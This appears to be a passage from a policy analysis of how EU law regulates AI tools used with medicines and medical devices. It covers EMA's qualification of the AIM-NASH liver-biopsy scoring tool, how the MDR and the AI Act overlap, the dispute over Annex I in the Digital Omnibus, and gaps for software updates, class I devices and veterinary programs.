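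Pathologists often disagree about how severe MASH looks in a biopsy, which makes it harder to tell whether a drug works. *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease trials* (Reuters, 2025) reported that PathAI trained the tool on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. One set of models marks features of the disease on the scanned slide, and another converts those markings into the standard scores for fat, inflammation, swollen liver cells ("ballooning") and scarring.

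The main validation compared AIM-NASH and individual pathologists against a reference score set by two expert readers, with a third to settle disagreements. According to EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), the tool agreed with the reference at least as well as individual pathologists did on scarring and fat, within a pre-defined margin. It did better on inflammation and ballooning, the features on which pathologists vary most. The comparison did not test whether the scores predict patient outcomes. PathAI also presented published re-analyses of completed trials, which EMA accepted as showing clearer results without added bias.

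AIM-NASH may only be used to help a single central pathologist select participants and measure results in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials. The pathologist must check that the sample is usable and accept or reject each score. The trial should use slides from one scanner, the Aperio AT2.

The opinion covers only the current, locked version of the tool. Major changes might require a new qualification. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so drug companies must document even minor changes in their marketing applications. The FDA (2025) qualified the same tool that December.

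EMA gave its opinion "without prejudice" to the MDR, the IVDR and the AI Act, so AIM-NASH's device status remains open. PathAI describes the platform AIM-NASH runs on as for "research use only". EMA accepted two uses, selecting trial participants and measuring results, which could have different status under device law. Selecting participants is closer to a medical purpose because the score can help decide who receives an experimental drug.

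The AIM-NASH opinion also fits poorly with the reflection paper, in which EMA says that a method submitted for qualification would "ideally" be independent of any particular device or software. Another company could then meet the same specification with its own product. The opinion covers only one version of one company's program, used with one scanner, so a competitor would need to prove its own tool.

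This is hard to avoid with machine learning, because two models built for the same task can make different errors. Under the reflection paper, suppliers of high-impact models are expected to take their specific systems through qualification. It is easier to imagine a method independent of software for a scoring scale or a measurement than for the model that produces the score.

### A dosing tool named in the product information

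Suppose a company seeks EU-wide authorisation for a drug that controls heart rhythm but can cause a fatal rhythm disturbance if the dose is too high. In the proposed Summary of Product Characteristics, the company tells doctors to use a named AI program, sold separately, which reads the patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) and uses it with a kidney test result to recommend a dose.

1. The program recommends treatment for an individual patient, so it is a medical device. MDCG gives software that recommends insulin doses as an example.
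2. It combines ECG data with a laboratory result. If the ECG contributes most to the recommendation, the MDR applies. A program that relied only on blood tests would fall under the IVDR.
3. A wrong recommendation could kill, which points to class III under Rule 11. For a less dangerous drug the program might be in class IIb or IIa, but not in class I, because it informs a treatment decision.
4. A notified body must therefore assess the program before the manufacturer can affix the CE mark.
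5. The program is itself a device and needs a notified body, so it is high-risk under Article 6(1). Once the high-risk duties apply, the notified body will check them in the same procedure.
6. EMA assesses the medicine as doctors would use it, with the program, and applies its expectations for AI that affects dosing. It will want evidence that the recommended doses are safe and effective.

EMA and the notified body would examine the same program for different purposes, but none of the formal links described above would require them to consult each other. The program falls under the MDR, so it is not a companion diagnostic. It is not part of a single product with the drug, so Article 117 does not apply. It is in class III, but it is not an implant and does not deliver the medicine, so the notified body need not consult an expert panel. The manufacturer may still ask a panel for advice. Even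 if the Commission authorised the drug first, the manufacturer could not sell the program for routine care without a CE mark.

### The same tool in a trial, without a CE mark

If the program sets doses only for participants in the drug's trial, it still has a medical purpose. But device law does not regard supplying an investigational device as placing it on the market, so the program can enter the trial without a notified body's certificate. The sponsor must instead follow the rules for drug trials and the MDR's rules on clinical investigations, which involve ethics committees and national authorities. If the tool were a diagnostic, the IVDR's rules on performance studies would apply. Citeline's *EU Clarifies Requirements On Use Of Assays* reports that EU regulators have published questions and answers on trials that combine a drug with a diagnostic test.

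The hospital exemption would not normally help a drug company, because it covers only devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. MDCG and the Board treat a clinical investigation of a high-risk AI device as testing in real-world conditions, which the AI Act allows before sale if the study complies with device law. On that reading, the full high-risk duties would not apply until the manufacturer wanted to market the device.

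If the program only analysed trial data and did not influence anyone's treatment, it would probably not be a device. No notified body would be involved and Article 6(1) would not apply, but EMA's requirements for trial analysis still would. EMA does not make a CE mark a general condition for accepting the evidence in either case. If the company later wanted to name the program in the product information, it would need a certified version for doctors to use. It would also have to show that this version recommends doses as reliably as the trial version, because the evidence for the drug came from the trial version.

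## Where do the rules overlap or leave gaps?

The rules overlap most for AI devices that need a notified body. From August 2028, their manufacturers must meet the AI Act's high-risk duties as well as device law. Gaps are more likely where a tool falls outside both laws, or where a medicine depends on software that EMA does not control.

### Which duties are new for device makers?

The double regulation that device makers complain about is greater for some duties than for others. The table compares four duties in the AI Act with the MDR. The Act's current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

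| Duty | AI Act | MDR | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Relevant, representative data for training, validation and testing; checks for bias | Clinical evidence for the intended patients; validation of the software | Partial; rules on training data are new |
| Logging | Automatic records of events throughout the system's life | No general duty for software to log its own operation | New |
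| Human oversight | A design that lets users understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | A design that reduces user errors; instructions for use | Partial |
| Monitoring after sale | A plan and a system for collecting data on performance | A plan and a system for collecting data on safety and performance; incident reports | Largely duplicated |

A manufacturer may build the AI Act's monitoring plan into its existing MDR plan. The Act also avoids most double reporting by requiring device makers to report only serious incidents that breach fundamental rights, such as discrimination. A company that reports a patient's injury under the MDR need not report it again under the Act.

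The AI Act's logging rules add to what the MDR requires. Under the MDR, a hospital can trace which device it bought, but it may be unable to reconstruct what a dosing program did in the hours before an overdose. The Act's data rules are also more specific than device law. Clinical evidence may show that a program performs badly in older women, but the MDR does not specify how the manufacturer should choose or examine its training data.

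Some oversight duties fall on hospitals, which must assign competent staff to oversee any high-risk system they use. The MDR, by contrast, mainly regulates manufacturers and suppliers. Rewriting the rules for manufacturers would not replace the hospitals' duty.

The comparison with the MDR suggests that the AI Act repeats some of device law and also adds to it. In the recitals to the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", but the same regulation lets the Commission remove duplicate duties.

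### What the overlap costs

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the technology industry, estimates that compliance costs a typical small firm up to €600,000. The figure is a forecast, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet, and DIGITALEUROPE wants lighter rules. Unlike a software company new to regulation, a device maker already has a quality system, a technical file and, in most cases, a notified body. If the estimate includes setting these up, it overstates the extra cost for a device maker.

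Parliament and the Council accepted part of the industry's complaint. They concluded that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. They based this on stakeholder consultations and experience with the parts of the Act already in force, but did not give a cost per company. The AI Omnibus offers smaller companies some relief, including a simplified technical documentation form that notified bodies must accept.

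The capacity of notified bodies is a separate problem, because those that assess devices also need designation under the AI Act. That designation is limited by type of technology as well as type of product. The AI Omnibus introduces codes that distinguish, for example, systems that process images from those based on generative AI. A manufacturer's usual notified body could therefore be allowed to assess its scan-reading software but not its new chatbot for patients.

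### The dispute over Annex I

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus to delay the high-risk duties but keep applying them directly to devices. Parliament went further and voted on 26 March 2026 to move every law in Section A of Annex I, including the MDR and IVDR, to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary from a Portuguese technology institute. Checks under device law would then have become the main route for AI devices, and only a few of the Act's provisions would have applied directly.

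The Council disagreed. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators expected a deal in late April but missed that date because of Annex I. The 7 May agreement kept medical devices in Section A of that annex and moved machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical technology companies, says devices stayed in Section A because the Council insisted on parallel requirements.

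MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that Parliament's version would have kept the safeguards on data, logging, transparency, robustness and human oversight. Manufacturers would have met them through device law, and notified bodies that already specialise in devices would have checked them. This has practical appeal because a reviewer who understands a disease and its treatment is well placed to judge whether an algorithm's errors matter. But the current rules already let the same notified body check AI Act and device law requirements in one procedure, so that does not require a move to Section B.

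The case for keeping devices in Section A is that the AI Act specifically addresses the risks of AI. Parliament and the Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, third-party attacks and lack of transparency. Device law covers some of these when they threaten safety or performance, but it has no full equivalent of the Act's protection of fundamental rights. Supporters of a single route can reply that lawmakers could add the missing requirements to device law.

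For high-risk AI in products under Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing, some final provisions and, in certain cases, rules on supervised test environments apply directly. The Act's duties on data, logging and oversight do not apply directly to these products. If medical devices moved to Section B before device law contained equivalent requirements, neither law would impose those duties in full for a time.

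For machinery, the AI Omnibus deals with this problem by requiring the Commission to write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality systems, logs, monitoring and incident reports. A similar obligation and deadline for medical devices would answer much of the objection to a single route, but lawmakers would still need to address hospitals' duties.

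In a September 2026 statement, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing organisations, warned against using the reform of device law to take devices out of the AI Act. Some TÜV organisations are notified bodies and earn fees from independent checks, so they have a clear commercial interest, as do the manufacturers on the other side, but the timing problem is real regardless.

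### How the AI Omnibus reduces the overlap

The amended Act narrows the definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous.

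In an infusion pump, AI that stops the flow after detecting a fault is still a safety component, but AI that rearranges the menu to suit a nurse's habits would normally not be one unless a malfunction could hide an alarm. Taylor Wessing welcomes the scope to exclude such ancillary features. The change makes little difference to stand-alone medical software, which counts as a product in its own right.

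The Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. These acts may limit specific AI Act duties that duplicate those in a product's own law, if that law provides equivalent or higher protection. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three months.

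This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include data governance, logging and human oversight. It does not cover Article 72, on monitoring after sale, where the duplication with device law is greatest, so manufacturers will have to rely on the existing option to combine their monitoring plans. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the Act's requirements into existing risk and quality management systems.

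Until delegated acts apply, manufacturers must prepare for both sets of duties. Even if the Commission meets its deadline, they will have at most a year to adjust before August 2028, and an extended objection period could halve that.

White & Case describes the single application as a way for a notified body (a certifier) to seek designation under the AI Act and product law in one procedure. The text allows this only where the product law itself provides for it. The MDR and IVDR date from 2017 and contain no joint procedure with the AI Act, so device law would have to change first.

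Meanwhile, existing device bodies may assess high-risk AI if they were already tested against certain requirements of the AI Act, including independence and competence, when they were designated for devices. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. It is unclear when this temporary power ends. A recital describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the high-risk duties begin. The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. Recitals cannot override an article, so a body with a pending application has a good argument that it may continue. Manufacturers would still be safer with a body already designated under the Act.

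### The pending move to Section B

The May agreement did not end the dispute, because the Commission had already proposed moving devices through a separate reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023. It proposed that reform on 16 December 2025, less than a month after its AI Omnibus had proposed keeping the Act's duties for devices. According to Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), the reform would simplify the MDR and IVDR, change the rules on EMA's support for the expert panels and amend Annex I of the AI Act.

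The amendment to Annex I of the AI Act would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B. An AI device that needs a notified body would still be high-risk, but the Act would apply to it only to a limited extent. Notified bodies would check AI-specific requirements as part of the ordinary device procedure. Taylor Wessing notes that the result would depend on the final text and on whether the necessary delegated acts and standards are in place before August 2028.

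Agence Europe's *Medical devices* reported in June 2026 that member states broadly support simpler device rules but want changes to the proposal. Experts at a conference in Barcelona in November also called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. Both positions leave open whether the AI duties belong in device law or in the AI Act, since lawmakers could also reduce duplication through the new delegated acts.

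In November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a vote in Parliament for December. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the health committee adopted its position on 3 December. The TÜV-Verband responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its criticism suggests that the committee supported at least some exemptions for devices. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text before the law can change, so devices remain in Section A for now.

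### When a dosing tool changes after the medicine's approval

Suppose the manufacturer of the heart-drug dosing program described earlier releases an update that is more accurate on average but recommends higher doses for patients with weak kidneys. Under device law, the manufacturer must assess the change, and the notified body must review it if it could affect the device's safety or performance. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a substantial modification will also require a new assessment under that Act.

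Neither the AI Act nor medical device law requires the notified body to ask EMA whether the evidence for the medicine is still valid. The drug company must tell medicines regulators about new information that could alter the medicine's balance of benefits and risks, and it needs approval to change the product information. But another company may own the program and may not tell the drug company about every update. If the product information names the program but not its version, it can remain accurate even when an update changes the doses the program recommends.

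EMA expects the drug company to define in advance which changes need regulatory evaluation, but this works only if a contract entitles the company to notice of updates. Companion diagnostics have a stronger safeguard. Under the IVDR, a manufacturer must tell its notified body before making changes that affect the test's suitability for the medicine, and the notified body may have to consult the medicines authority again. The MDR has no equivalent rule for dosing software, so EMA may not learn of a change that affects how doctors use the drug.

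Updates also affect whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. A manufacturer that lawfully places a type of high-risk system on the market before 2 August 2028 may keep selling that type without meeting those duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other systems, a company could have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. The MDR would still apply in full, but old AI devices could remain in use for years without meeting the Act's logging and data requirements.

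### AI devices without a notified body

Most AI devices in class I, and non-sterile diagnostics in class A, do not need a notified body, so they are not subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties under Annex I. Device law still requires the manufacturer to prepare a technical file and monitor the product after sale, and national authorities can act if the product is unsafe. The AI Act's other rules may also apply, including the high-risk duties if the device has a use listed in Annex III.

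Class I software doesn't get an independent check before sale and, in most cases, isn't subject to the AI Act's specific duties on training data, logging and oversight. The manufacturer also chooses the class. If it wrongly puts a diagnostic program in class I, no notified body will review the file, and the error may go unnoticed until an authority inspects the product or a patient is harmed.

This gap is currently small because Rule 11 puts little medical software in class I. It could grow if the reform of device law reduced the number of devices that need a notified body. Under the present AI Act, a device that no longer needed a notified body would also stop being high-risk under Annex I, so a change in device classes could remove both the notified body's review and the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

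### AI for animals

A program that recommends antibiotic doses for cattle falls outside medical device law, so it cannot be high-risk under the AI Act as a medical device. Animal care is also not one of the high-risk areas listed in Annex III of the Act. No notified body has to check the program before a farmer or vet uses it.

Veterinary medicines law still governs the antibiotic, including its approved uses and how long after treatment an animal's meat or milk must stay out of the food chain. If a company relied on the program to support an application or named it in the product information, EMA could examine how the program affected the evidence. The AI Act's transparency duties may also apply.

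These checks may not cover a separately sold program that has no role in a medicine's application. The vet may notice a bad recommendation, but the law does not require an independent body to test the software first. An incorrect dose could also cause harm beyond the animal by leaving unsafe residues in food or contributing to antibiotic resistance. Moving human devices between sections of Annex I would not affect these programs.

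### AI used to develop medicines

Most AI that companies use in drug development falls outside the AI Act's high-risk duties, and EMA's reflection paper does not bind companies. Binding rules on trials, manufacturing and safety reporting narrow this gap because they still apply when companies use AI. EMA can also recommend refusing a medicine if it does not trust the evidence, which may deter a company that has spent years on a trial more than a fine would.

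No independent body has to check a trial-analysis model before its first use in a trial. The software supplier has no general duty to submit the model to EMA, and the drug company makes the first assessment of its regulatory impact. If the company underestimates that impact, assessors may not know to ask for the training data or test results. Inspections and assessors' questions can still expose the problem.

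Making every guideline binding would also have drawbacks. A rule that suits a model that measures tumours could be excessive for one that ranks molecules, and lawmakers might struggle to update it as methods change. A narrower duty to disclose any AI that substantially affects the main evidence would address the visibility problem more directly. The proposed Biotech Act would require EMA to issue guidance, but that alone would not make the guidance binding on companies.

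### Does the medicines reform help?

Parliament gave final approval to the wider reform of medicines law on 25 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026) describes measures on shortages, earlier entry of generic medicines and up to 11 years of combined regulatory protection for new medicines. These measures do not address the four gaps.

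Two other parts of the reform are more relevant to AI. Regulatory sandboxes let companies and authorities test new approaches under supervision, and "adaptive frameworks" let the Commission adjust certain rules for new technologies. RAPS's *Euro Convergence EU pharmaceutical overhaul brings challenges hope for better regulation* reports that a speaker gave autonomous AI as an example of a technology that challenges the current rules. He also said the reform would make the rules clearer for products that fall under several legal frameworks.

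Regulators could use a sandbox or an adaptive framework to test a procedure for updating dosing software, or a disclosure rule for AI in trials. But a sandbox helps only the projects admitted to it, and the Commission must write an adaptive framework before it can take effect. The reform does not bring veterinary software under the MDR or require a notified body for class I devices.

The Commission has also promised to analyse what the AI Omnibus means for medicines, but it is unclear whether the analysis has been published. It would be most useful if it explained how the new power to limit duplicate duties affects software that a medicine depends on, because a duty that looks redundant under device law may still produce logs or performance data that EMA needs.
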